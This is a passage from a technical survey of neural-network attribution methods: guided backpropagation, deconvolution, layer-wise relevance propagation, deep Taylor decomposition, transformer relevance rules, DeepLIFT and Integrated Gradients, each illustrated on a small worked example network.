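At the input (2, 1), a signal of 1 passed back from the output of the example network reaches the hidden units as 1, −1 and 3, which are their output weights. The last three columns show how much of this signal each rule lets through.

| Unit | z | R | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
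| h2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Result for (x1, x2) | | | (0, 2) | (−2, 4) | (1, 1) |

Deconvolution sends its largest signal through h3, although h3 is off at this input and contributes nothing to the output. Its rule doesn't use z, and this network has no pooling, so the result is (−2, 4) for every input. Such an attribution can't explain a particular prediction, which is the problem Springenberg and colleagues encountered.

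Guided backpropagation drops h2 and h3 and keeps only the gradient of h1. Removing x1 would raise the output, but the method gives x1 a positive score because it drops h2, through which x1 lowers the output.

For a network with one hidden layer, guided backpropagation computes the exact gradient of a different network, the one that remains after we delete every hidden unit with a negative output weight. In this example, that network is h1 + 3·h3. It is hard to see why its gradient would be useful.

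The extra condition also makes the map depend less on the class. We can add a second class score, 2·h1 − 3·h2 + h3, to the example network. The new score's gradient at (2, 1) is (−1, 5), which differs from the first score's gradient, (0, 2), even in sign. Guided backpropagation gives (2, 2) for the new score and (1, 1) for the first, and these become the same map when rescaled for display.

### What determines the picture

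In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi examined how much these pictures depend on the unit they are supposed to explain. The backward pass uses the choice of unit and a record of the forward pass, which consists of the switches and the ReLU masks (which units were on). Mahendran and Vedaldi built eight backward networks, with and without the switches, the forward masks and the backward ReLU, and compared them on one photograph.

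The backward ReLU made the most difference, because edges appeared only with it. The forward masks made the picture sharper still. The switches mattered least, and a version with both kinds of ReLU mask but no switches was arguably crisper than the deconvnet with switches.

They then kept the record of the forward pass fixed and started the signal in turn from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely changed, particularly when the signal started in a deep layer. Zeiler and Fergus's procedure would tend to hide this because it used photographs that strongly excited each channel, which were already typical of the channel before the deconvnet was applied.

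Mahendran and Vedaldi explained the result by analogy with the Fourier transform, which represents a picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase. If we keep the phases but replace the strengths with random numbers, the edges in the picture remain recognisable. The switches and masks likewise record where units fired but not how strongly, and that seems to be enough to reproduce the outlines.

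Their last experiment used each type of map as a starting point for separating objects from backgrounds in 4,276 photographs. With AlexNet, the overlap between the computed and the true outlines was 57.1% for the gradient, 55.6% for their version of guided backpropagation and 48.3% for the deconvnet. A blurry blob, the same for every picture, achieved 46.3%, so the deconvnet's detailed maps contained little information about where the object was. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that the sharper maps did no better than the fuzzy gradient because the segmentation algorithm worked better with diffuse maps, since a map that highlights only the boundary of an object can leave a hole in the middle.

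### A proof of image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained the sharpness mathematically. They considered an untrained network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance c². They proved that guided backpropagation still returns approximately the input picture for every class if N is large enough.

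Take one patch y of the picture, of the size that a filter covers. Let w be a filter and V the weight that connects its response to the class score. Guided backpropagation multiplies each filter that is on by ReLU(V) and adds up the results. With many filters, the average approaches its expected value, and because V and w are independent, this splits into two factors:

```
E[ReLU(V)] · E[w · 1(w·y > 0)]  =  c/√(2π) · c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖
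```

Here 1(w·y > 0) is 1 when the filter is on and 0 when it is off. The right-hand side is the rescaled patch. V has the same distribution for every class, so the class makes no difference.

The filters can be pictured as arrows pointing in all directions. The forward ReLU keeps only the arrows within 90 degrees of y, and the backward ReLU prevents negative weights. The sideways parts of the remaining arrows cancel, so their average points along y. Both conditions are necessary for this. The gradient keeps the right arrows but gives half of them negative weights, while deconvolution uses positive weights but keeps arrows in every direction. Nie and colleagues proved that both methods produce approximately random noise in this network.

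The last step of the proof recombines the overlapping patches and assumes that they all have the same length ‖y‖, which isn't true of patches from real photographs. Because each recovered patch is divided by its length, the formula suggests that faint regions will be relatively stronger in the recovered picture than in the original.

The proof also explains why convolution matters. The number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of values each filter covers. Nie and colleagues estimated that on the order of a thousand filters keeps the error below 0.1 when each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 values. A unit in a fully connected layer takes in all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture, so the same formula requires roughly 15 million units.

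Their experiments supported this. When the networks had random weights, guided backpropagation on a photograph of a tabby cat produced a recognisable cat in a convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise in a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. The fully connected network did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters even when it had 70,000 hidden units and the picture was reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

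The deconvnet needs pooling to recover the picture. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to the random network, the deconvnet's output changed from noise to a recognisable picture. Max-pooling usually selects a position where the unit was on, so passing the signal back only to that position has nearly the same effect as the missing forward mask. The match is never perfect, because pooling skips some units that were on and sometimes selects one that was off. Nie and colleagues thought this might explain the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

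### Trained networks

Attribution methods are used to explain trained networks, so the result's importance depends largely on whether it extends beyond random ones. Nie and colleagues had no theorem for trained networks, but offered a two-part argument. First, trained filters respond only to certain patterns, mostly edges in the first layer, so patches without those patterns drop out and the image is only partly recovered. Second, they argued that all units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer image classifier, send back nearly the same picture. Combining these pictures with positive weights gives that picture again, whichever class the signal started from.

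The evidence for this second part is weak. They plotted the incoming weights of two units as histograms and found the histograms very similar. But a histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which connection, so two units can have identical histograms and respond to quite different inputs.

The experiments on the trained network are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. A large distance is not a merit in itself, since two maps of pure noise also differ. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two hardly did. Selvaraju and colleagues had presented similar constancy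 in Grad-CAM as robustness, but they computed maps for the same classes throughout, whereas here the class to be explained had changed from panda to busby.

In a further test, they gave VGG-16 its trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background from the guided-backpropagation map. Training the final, fully connected layers as well made almost no difference to the map, although the network can't classify anything unless they are trained. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found similar insensitivity to later layers in several other methods. Sarpong and Commey count guided backpropagation's failure on a related weight-randomisation test among the strongest empirical criticisms of the method.

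One disagreement remains, over whether the plain gradient is sensitive to the class. Nie and colleagues say it is and cite Mahendran and Vedaldi in support, but Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that the gradient's maps, too, barely changed with the chosen unit. Both may be right, because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye, and individual gradient values can change a lot while the bright region stays on the same object.

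### Which part of the input the network used

Nie and colleagues concluded that deconvolution and guided backpropagation are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, agree that the methods recover the input but interpret this more favourably. They prove the recovery for a wider group of methods and under a weaker assumption, that the random filters are equally likely to point in any direction. They also note that the independence used in the one-layer proof breaks down in deeper networks, and they prove a separate theorem about how recovery carries over from one layer to the next.

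They argue that the maps show the information in the input that the network used, and are not scores. In a trained VGG-16, the map for a photograph of a bird kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches because, they say, the background did not activate units in the higher layers.

To test this, they fed guided-backpropagation maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier. When the output stayed about the same as for the original picture, the network was more likely to have classified that picture correctly. This is some evidence that the maps contain information relevant to the prediction. But a plain copy of the picture would also keep the output the same, so the test can't show whether a map isolates what the network used or just reproduces what was in the picture.

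Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that separating the two is difficult even in a linear model. Suppose one microphone records a voice y plus a hum ε, and a second records only the hum, so x1 = y + ε and x2 = ε. A model that recovers the voice computes x1 − x2, with weights (1, −1). The second recording contains no voice, but its weight is the same size as the first's because subtracting the second recording cancels the hum.

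A linear model has no ReLUs, so the gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all return the weights, (1, −1). The weights correctly describe how the output responds to the recordings. But the deconvnet was meant to reconstruct what the model detected, and the weights do not do this, because the voice lies along (1, 0).

Kindermans and colleagues proposed learning that direction from data. Their method, PatternNet, measures how each input varies with the output over many examples. Here x1 varies with the voice and x2 doesn't, so the estimate is (1, 0). The result depends on the examples as well as the model. If the voice leaked into the second microphone in a new set of recordings, PatternNet would give a different answer for the same weights.

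## Relevance propagation and importance as a conserved share of the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a fixed total. It divides the score among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below, and continues down to the pixels without losing any of the total. A pixel's importance is the share that reaches it, which LRP researchers call its relevance. Slopes and reconstructions don't have to add up to the output. At (2, 1), the example network's output is 1, but its gradient, (0, 2), and the guided backpropagation result, (1, 1), each sum to 2.

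Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They objected to gradients because a function's slope at a point has no direct relationship to its value there. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) applied LRP to newsgroup posts in *What is relevant in a text document?*. They wrote that, for a picture of a car, LRP should show "what makes this image a car at all".

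### What conservation requires

Write R_i for the relevance of unit i, and R_i←j for the message from unit j to unit i below it, meaning the amount of relevance that j passes down to i. Bach and colleagues impose two requirements on the messages, which together give the conservation equation:

```
each unit passes on all it has:        Σ_i R_i←j = R_j
each unit keeps all it receives:       R_i = Σ_j R_i←j
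so every layer has the same total:     f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_pixels R
```

The total here is f(x), whereas completeness concerns the difference between f(x) and the output at a baseline. Bach and colleagues had in mind a classifier with a threshold at zero, where a positive output means that the object is present and zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. That is harder to defend for a network with a thousand class scores, since adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability. (In the example network the output at (0, 0) is 0, so the two totals coincide.)

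Like completeness, conservation does not determine the shares. Bach and colleagues stated this themselves: a decomposition that conserves the output is neither unique nor guaranteed to mean anything. Their counterexample is a linear classifier. If c_d is the contribution of input d, and we leave out the constant term, one way to divide the output is

```
R_d = f(x) · |c_d| / Σ |c|
```

This conserves the output exactly, but every input gets the same sign as the prediction, so none can count as evidence against it. The last layer of the example network is such a classifier, with contributions of 2 from h1 and −1 from h2. The formula gives them 2/3 and 1/3, so h2 receives credit for an output it lowered. Bach and colleagues preferred to give each input its own contribution plus an equal part of the constant, which here means 2 and −1, and called this more plausible for many classification problems.

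The paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) defines it as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm or the solution of an objective, so procedures that give different maps can all qualify. Further constraints discussed in the paper, such as giving a larger share to an input with a larger contribution, still leave the exact values open. Checking that the relevance adds up to the output can therefore expose a faulty LRP program, but it can't show that the relevance went to the right pixels.

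### Three rules and the problems they solve

Computing relevance requires a rule for the messages. Let z_ij = x_i·w_ij be the contribution of unit i to unit j, and let z_j be the sum of these contributions plus the bias b_j. A superscript + or − keeps only the positive or only the negative contributions, with the bias counted as a contribution.

```
proportional:  R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j
epsilon:       R_i←j = (z_ij / (z_j ± ε)) · R_j          (± takes the sign of z_j)
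alpha-beta:    R_i←j = (α · z⁺_ij / z⁺_j + β · z⁻_ij / z⁻_j) · R_j,   α + β = 1
```

In a linear network, each input's contribution is its share of the output. The proportional rule also uses contributions as shares in nonlinear networks. After a ReLU the shares are no longer exact, but Bach and colleagues argued that they are still a sensible measure, because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows and maps zero to zero. The ReLU needs no rule of its own, since it has one input and one output and the relevance passes through it unchanged. The bias also receives a share of the relevance, and that share never reaches the pixels.

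This rule can assign very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives 10 from one input and −9.9 from another. The sum is 0.1, so the inputs get relevances of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule limits this by enlarging the denominator. Setting ε = 0.1 halves the relevances to 50 and −49.5, but they now add up to 0.5 because ε absorbs the rest. As ε grows, it absorbs nearly all of the relevance.

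The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by normalising positive and negative contributions separately. It needs no stabiliser, and the user can choose how to weight evidence for and against the class. Conservation does not determine these weights, because it holds for any α and β that add up to 1 as long as a unit has contributions of both signs. Later papers reverse the sign of β and write the constraint as α − β = 1, but the popular setting α = 1, β = 0 is the same in both conventions.

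### Four conserved answers for one prediction

In the example network, for the input (2, 1), the output starts with a relevance of 1. With a negligible ε, the epsilon rule sends 2 to h1 and −1 to h2. The sum in h1 consists of 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and −1 from the bias, so its relevance of 2 divides into 2, 1 and −1. The sum in h2 consists of 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, so its relevance of −1 divides into −2 and 1. In total, x1 gets 0, x2 gets 2 and the bias absorbs −1.

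With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, so all the relevance goes to h1 and then splits 2 to 1 between x1 and x2.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Epsilon, bias shared equally among inputs | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 2/3 | 7/3 | −2 |

Every row adds up to 1, yet x1 has no importance in the first row and twice the importance of x2 in the third. The first row equals gradient times input, as the epsilon rule always does in a ReLU network when ε is negligible, so it has the same saturation problem. The second row spreads the bias over the inputs instead of letting it absorb relevance, as Arras and colleagues did for text. This seemingly minor change makes x1 count against the output, and only this row gives x1 the sign one would expect from removing it.

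### Deep Taylor decomposition

Later in 2015, several of the same researchers wrote that the choice among these rules had been "mainly heuristic". In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) set out to derive the rules from something more basic.

They began with a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point, an input x̃ at which the output is zero:

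```
f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p),   with f(x̃) = 0
```

The first term is zero at a root, so the remaining terms, one per pixel, sum to the score, apart from the approximation error. A good root resembles the original picture with only the detected object missing. In one illustration, the root is a photograph of a building with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged.

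Searching for such a root for a whole network is slow and may fail, and Bach and colleagues had already warned that the nearest root can look identical to the original picture. Montavon and colleagues therefore expanded one unit at a time, treating each unit's relevance as a function of the layer below, which is why the method is called "deep" Taylor decomposition.

The unit h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) shows how it works. At (2, 1) its value is 2, and we take its relevance to be 2 as well. Both slopes are 1, and the roots lie on the line x1 + x2 = 1, so each input's relevance is just its distance from the root:

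| Root point | How to reach it from (2, 1) | Relevance of (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | go to the nearest point on the line | (1, 1) |
| (2/3, 1/3) | shrink both inputs in proportion | (4/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 1) | lower x1 only | (2, 0) |

The first root leads to the w² rule, which Montavon and colleagues proposed for inputs that can take any value. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The second leads to the z⁺ rule, for inputs that cannot be negative, such as ReLU outputs. It shrinks only the inputs with positive weights and is identical to the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. A further rule uses the darkest and brightest values a pixel can have. The third root is also on the line, but none of their rules uses it.

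Bach and colleagues had offered this rule as one setting among many, and it now had a derivation, at least for a single layer. Montavon and colleagues called a heatmap consistent if it conserves the output and contains no negative values, and they acknowledged that the second condition assumes a model without contradictory evidence. The derivation depends on this assumption, which may be reasonable for a detector that outputs how much of an object is present. The assumption fails for the example network, where h2 is contradictory evidence at (2, 1), and this is why the z⁺ rule can give x1 a positive score.

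They also pointed out that consistency is a weak requirement. A map that spreads the output evenly over all the pixels is consistent, and so is one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. In their view, the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest of the specification implicitly. To test their rules, they trained a small network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. As they had proved, the relevances were never negative and added up to the output. The maps put most of the relevance on the target digit, but so did the maps from sensitivity analysis, which were patchier.

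### Objections to the root points

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory doesn't support the rules in deep networks. A ReLU network is linear only in patches, so a first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same patch as the input, but the error can be arbitrarily large if it doesn't. The root (0, 1) in the table above lies in a different patch, because h2 switches off and h3 switches on between the input and the root. They also prove that expanding layer by layer does not help, because it can never enlarge the region of permissible roots.

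Montavon and colleagues required every bias to be zero or negative so that the origin would always be a root. h1 meets this requirement with a bias of −1, but its output and slope are both zero at the origin, so an expansion there assigns nothing to either input.

A more general objection applies when we can choose any root within the permitted region. If the root stays the same for nearby inputs, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root. This is awkward for the theory because the noisiness of gradients was part of its motivation. If the root moves with the input, its movement affects the relevances in the layer below, and Sixt and Landgraf show that a suitable choice of root can justify any explanation.

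In practice, people apply the rules without computing any roots. This shortcut assumes that a unit's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, but Sixt and Landgraf note that the factor can be constant only within a patch. They computed the implied roots for 1,000 random inputs to an untrained three-layer network with ten units per layer. Each of the four rules they tried sometimes gave a root outside the right patch, and the gamma rule (a later variant that boosts positive weights) had the same gradient at the root as at the input in only 38.7% of cases. Such a network is not typical, but one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, and larger networks have more and smaller patches.

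These results undermine the use of deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust a map from a deep network. The single-unit derivation still holds, though its answer depends on the choice of root. The results don't explain why purely positive rules give nearly the same map for every class, which Sixt and colleagues had already traced to the convergence of products of positive matrices. Advice on choosing rules has remained informal. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 guide by Montavon and others, who tell users to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

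### Attention and layer normalisation

The 2015 rules require each unit to add up separate terms, one per input, and then apply a function to the sum. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that don't have this form.

A transformer represents each word or image patch by a vector. In an attention layer, each new vector is a weighted average of the old ones, and the network computes the weights from those same vectors with a softmax. The layer therefore multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on all of them.

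Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what this does to conservation, using gradient times input as the starting rule. For a plain product a·b, this rule gives a·b to each factor, twice the output in total. Attention is more complicated, and under some simplifying assumptions the error depends on the covariance between the token vectors and the scores that determine the weights. For layer normalisation they proved that

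```
Σ R(inputs) = (1 − Var / (Var + ε)) · Σ R(outputs)
```

where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 1% of the variance, about 1% of the relevance survives. The reason is that scaling up all the inputs together barely changes the layer's output, and the sum of gradient times input measures exactly this change.

Ali and colleagues replaced both steps with what they called "ad-hoc" rules that conserve relevance by design. They treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, so that each layer becomes linear and the old proportional rule applies. A programmer can do this by stopping the gradient at two places and computing gradient times input. The resulting maps did better than existing methods in most of their tests. But the vectors that determine the attention weights get no relevance for that role, so the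 maps omit any influence a word has by directing attention to another word.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance flow through the attention weights as well. At each product they give half of the relevance to each factor, and for the softmax they derived a rule from a Taylor expansion at the input itself:

```
R_i = x_i · (R'_i − s_i · Σ_j R'_j)
```

Here x_i is an input of the softmax, s_i the matching output and R' the relevance arriving from above. This rule does not pass on all the relevance it receives. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by arguing that a softmax over N inputs returns 1/N for each even if every input is zero, so part of its output is a kind of hidden bias that no input should get credit for. Ali and colleagues had argued for strict conservation, but Achtibat and colleagues add that most versions of the rule that enforce it are numerically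 unstable. Both positions have merit, but if relevance can go to a hidden bias and still count as conserved, the conservation equation rules out even less than it did in 2015.

Under the halving rule, an input's share depends on the order of multiplication, a defect that *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (2·3)·4, the output of 24 divides into shares of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2·(3·4), which is the same function, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. The paper also compares two attention networks without a softmax that differ only in the order of multiplication, and their relevance scores for images of handwritten digits differ too.

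You and colleagues also measured how well the scores agree with leave-one-out, the change in output after removing one feature. For a language model classifying film reviews, the older rule of Ali and colleagues agreed better than AttnLRP, although AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete features in order of importance. However, leave-one-out is not an obvious standard for LRP, because its scores need not add up to the output. Removing any factor of the product lowers it from 24 to 0, so the three leave-one-out scores are 24 each and add up to 72. The complaint that LRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication is more serious, because it doesn't rely on any outside standard.

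Researchers keep finding parts of the transformer that earlier rules left out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions did not redistribute relevance through the blocks between the attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* shows that ignoring the positional encoding, the part of the input that records each word's position, breaks conservation again.

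### Rules for operations instead of layers

Relevance propagation seemed to need a new rule for every new type of layer. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) proposed DynamicLRP, which instead attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, because there are far fewer of these than types of layer. Rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in fifteen models for images, text and sound, without model-specific code.

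The main obstacle was that deep-learning software stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. The gradient of a sum a + b doesn't depend on a or b, so the software doesn't store them, but a relevance rule needs them. DynamicLRP therefore issues a "promise" at such a step, continues backward until it can recover the missing values, and then fills in the postponed relevance.

Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP on a vision transformer by removing image patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the gap between the two curves of the model's score. The gap was 1.46 for both DynamicLRP and AttnLRP, and 0.10 for Integrated Gradients. For this test, Lee and Millan Arias had tuned DynamicLRP's rules to resemble AttnLRP's and skipped the softmax. The framework applies rules automatically, but someone still has to choose them.

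Their rule for addition shows how much freedom remains in choosing how to divide relevance. It divides the relevance of a + b in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. Bach and colleagues had used this formula as their example of a decomposition that conserves the output without being realistic. The rule keeps the shares bounded when a and b nearly cancel, but it gives a negative term credit for a positive sum. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), which applies LRP to a model of the atmosphere, instead gives each branch an equal share of the relevance at skip connections, where a layer's input is added to its output.

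### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), from some of the Berlin institutions where LRP began, offers a more systematic account. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players move a token from the output toward the inputs. The turn passes to the opponent when the token crosses a negative weight and stays with the same player when the weight is positive. An input's attribution is the total weight of the paths that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the opponent's.

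In the Stopping Game, the player whose turn it is decides at each unit whether to stop or continue, and the best strategy is to continue exactly when the unit is active. A path's weight is the product of the absolute values of the network weights along it. In the example network at (2, 1), one path reaches x1 through h1 on the first player's turn, and another reaches it through h2 on the opponent's turn. Both have weight 1, so x1 gets 1 − 1 = 0. Two paths reach x2, both on the first player's turn, because the path through h2 crosses two negative weights. So x2 gets 2. These values match the gradient, (0, 2), and the paper proves that they do so in general. The path weights also show the two separate effects of x1, which cancel in the gradient.

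The Routing Game also lets the players choose which input to move to. A term in the payoff rewards them for spreading their choices, and the temperature τ sets its strength. The probability of choosing an input is proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1, the probabilities match the contributions, and the paper proves that the attribution equals the alpha-beta rule for any permitted α and β. This extends the rule's justification to settings with negative evidence, since deep Taylor decomposition had justified only the setting without it.

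The gradient and the alpha-beta rules come from different games, and the user must choose between them because nothing in the network determines which to use. The user also sets α, β, ε and τ. Lowering τ to 0.5 with α = 1 and β = 0 changes the attribution in the example network from (2/3, 1/3) to (0.8, 0.2). For transformers, the theory holds the attention weights and the normalisation fixed, as Ali and colleagues did, so it doesn't explain how the attention weights were determined. The paper acknowledges these limits and calls its results "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities".

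On a vision transformer, the best version of the game placed 71% of its attribution inside the object's outline, compared with 64% for the best earlier method. That version used a temperature of 0.4 and other adjustments, which the researchers had selected for localisation on a separate set of pictures. The exact alpha-beta rule derived in the theorem placed only 51% inside the outline. The researchers also removed the parts of the picture with the highest attribution and measured how much of the score remained, where lower is better. On this test the tuned version did worst of the three, at 7.48, compared with 6.97 for the exact rule and 6.43 for AttnLRP.

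## Occlusion, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and importance as difference from a baseline

We can also find out what a feature contributes by removing it and seeing what changes. Occlusion, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are all based on this idea. Their results depend on the baseline used to represent a missing feature and, when features interact, on which other features are still present when we remove one.

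### Covering part of the picture

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier recognised the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball".

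They concluded from three such pictures, a small sample, that the network was locating the objects. The pictures also show why a channel's activity is a poor guide to its contribution. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel responded to the lettering, but covering a wheel harmed the classification most.

Occlusion measures a change in output that really happens. However, the map depends on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues covered one picture with squares of several sizes, and the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. A very small square hides little that the neighbouring pixels don't also show. For their own comparisons they set one feature at a time to zero:

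```
R_i = S(x) − S(x with x_i = 0)
```

In the example network at (2, 1), removing x1 raises the output from 1 to 3, and removing x2 lowers it from 1 to −1. Occlusion therefore gives scores of (−2, 2). These scores add up to 0, but removing both features lowers the output by 1. The score for a patch covering both features therefore can't be calculated from their separate scores.

### Gradient times input

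Occlusion needs a separate run of the network for every feature. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described a shortcut: multiply the gradient of the output with respect to each feature by the feature's value. Ancona and colleagues write that this was at first meant to make the maps sharper. The product is also the first-order Taylor estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, and one backward pass gives this estimate for all the features.

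In the example network, the result is (0, 2). The estimate for x2 is exact because the output falls linearly as x2 goes from 1 to 0. Because of saturation, the estimate for x1 is 0 instead of the true value, −2.

The map's sharpness is a weak argument for the method. The map is the gradient multiplied by the photograph, so some of its detail comes from the photograph, and Ancona and colleagues say it is unclear how much. A feature with the value zero also gets a score of zero, even if the network relies heavily on that value.

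### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues used gradient times input mainly as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT. The version of DeepLIFT that people now use comes from a second paper, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

Their main motive was saturation, which they illustrated with a network that needs only one of its two inputs:

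```
y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2)
```

When both inputs are 1, they together produce the whole output of 1, but both slopes are 0, so the gradient assigns neither input any importance. Occlusion also assigns them none, because removing either input alone doesn't change the output.

Shrikumar and colleagues also objected to sudden jumps in attribution scores. The unit ReLU(x − 10) starts to respond when x passes 10. Just above that point its output is still almost zero, but the score that gradient times input gives x jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, and the bias gets −10.

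DeepLIFT runs the network twice, on the input and on a baseline, and records how much every unit changes between the two. It then works backward much as the gradient does, but at each nonlinear function it replaces the slope with the ratio of the two changes. This is the Rescale rule. If z is the sum that enters a unit, h the unit's output, and Δ the difference from the baseline, then

```
multiplier = Δh / Δz
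```

Multiplying the weights and these ratios along each route, and adding up the routes, gives a number for each feature. Multiplying that number by the feature's own change gives its attribution. Here are the ratios for the example network with the baseline (0, 0):

| Unit | z at (0, 0) | z at (2, 1) | Δz | Δh | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
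| h3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

For x1, the routes add up to 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, and x1 changes by 2, so its attribution is −2/3. For x2, they add up to 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, and x2 changes by 1, so its attribution is 5/3. The two attributions sum to the output, 1. The gradient's multipliers would have been 1, 1 and 0, so the only difference is at h1, which is off for the first third of the way from the baseline. In the network with two redundant inputs, each input gets 1/2.

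Shrikumar and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the picture, to turn one digit into another. Integrated Gradients, which also deals with saturation, did about as well as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues took this as a sign that saturation and jumps are uncommon on such data.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient but stopped relying on its value at a single point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

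```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i at the point x′ + t·(x − x′) dt
```

The straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2t, t). For the first third of the line, h1 is off and the gradient is (−1, 1). After that, h1 is on and the gradient is (0, 2). The average gradient is (−1/3, 5/3), and multiplying it by the input changes, 2 and 1, gives the attribution (−2/3, 5/3), the same as DeepLIFT's. The two methods agree here because the network has one hidden layer, where a unit's average slope along the line equals Δh/Δz, but they can differ in deeper networks.

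Programmers approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, there are too few points.

Sundararajan and colleagues draw their best practical evidence from a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given protein. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. On inspecting the architecture, they found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so the network did treat such atoms identically. They had used attribution to find a defect that they could confirm by other means, which is rare in this literature.

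### Axioms as an argument against other methods

Sundararajan and colleagues did not rest their case on examples. They proposed axioms that any attribution method should satisfy and argued that most existing methods break at least one. Three matter most here. One is completeness, and the other two are new:

- *Sensitivity.* If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. (This is unrelated to defining importance as sensitivity. The gradient breaks this axiom.)
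- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

Saturation is enough to show that the gradient breaks sensitivity. For the other methods they used a pair of small networks:

```
A = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )
B = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )
```

In network A, if x1 is above 1, the output falls as x2 rises from zero. But the backward signal that reaches ReLU(x2) is always negative, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation block it and always assign x2 an attribution of zero.

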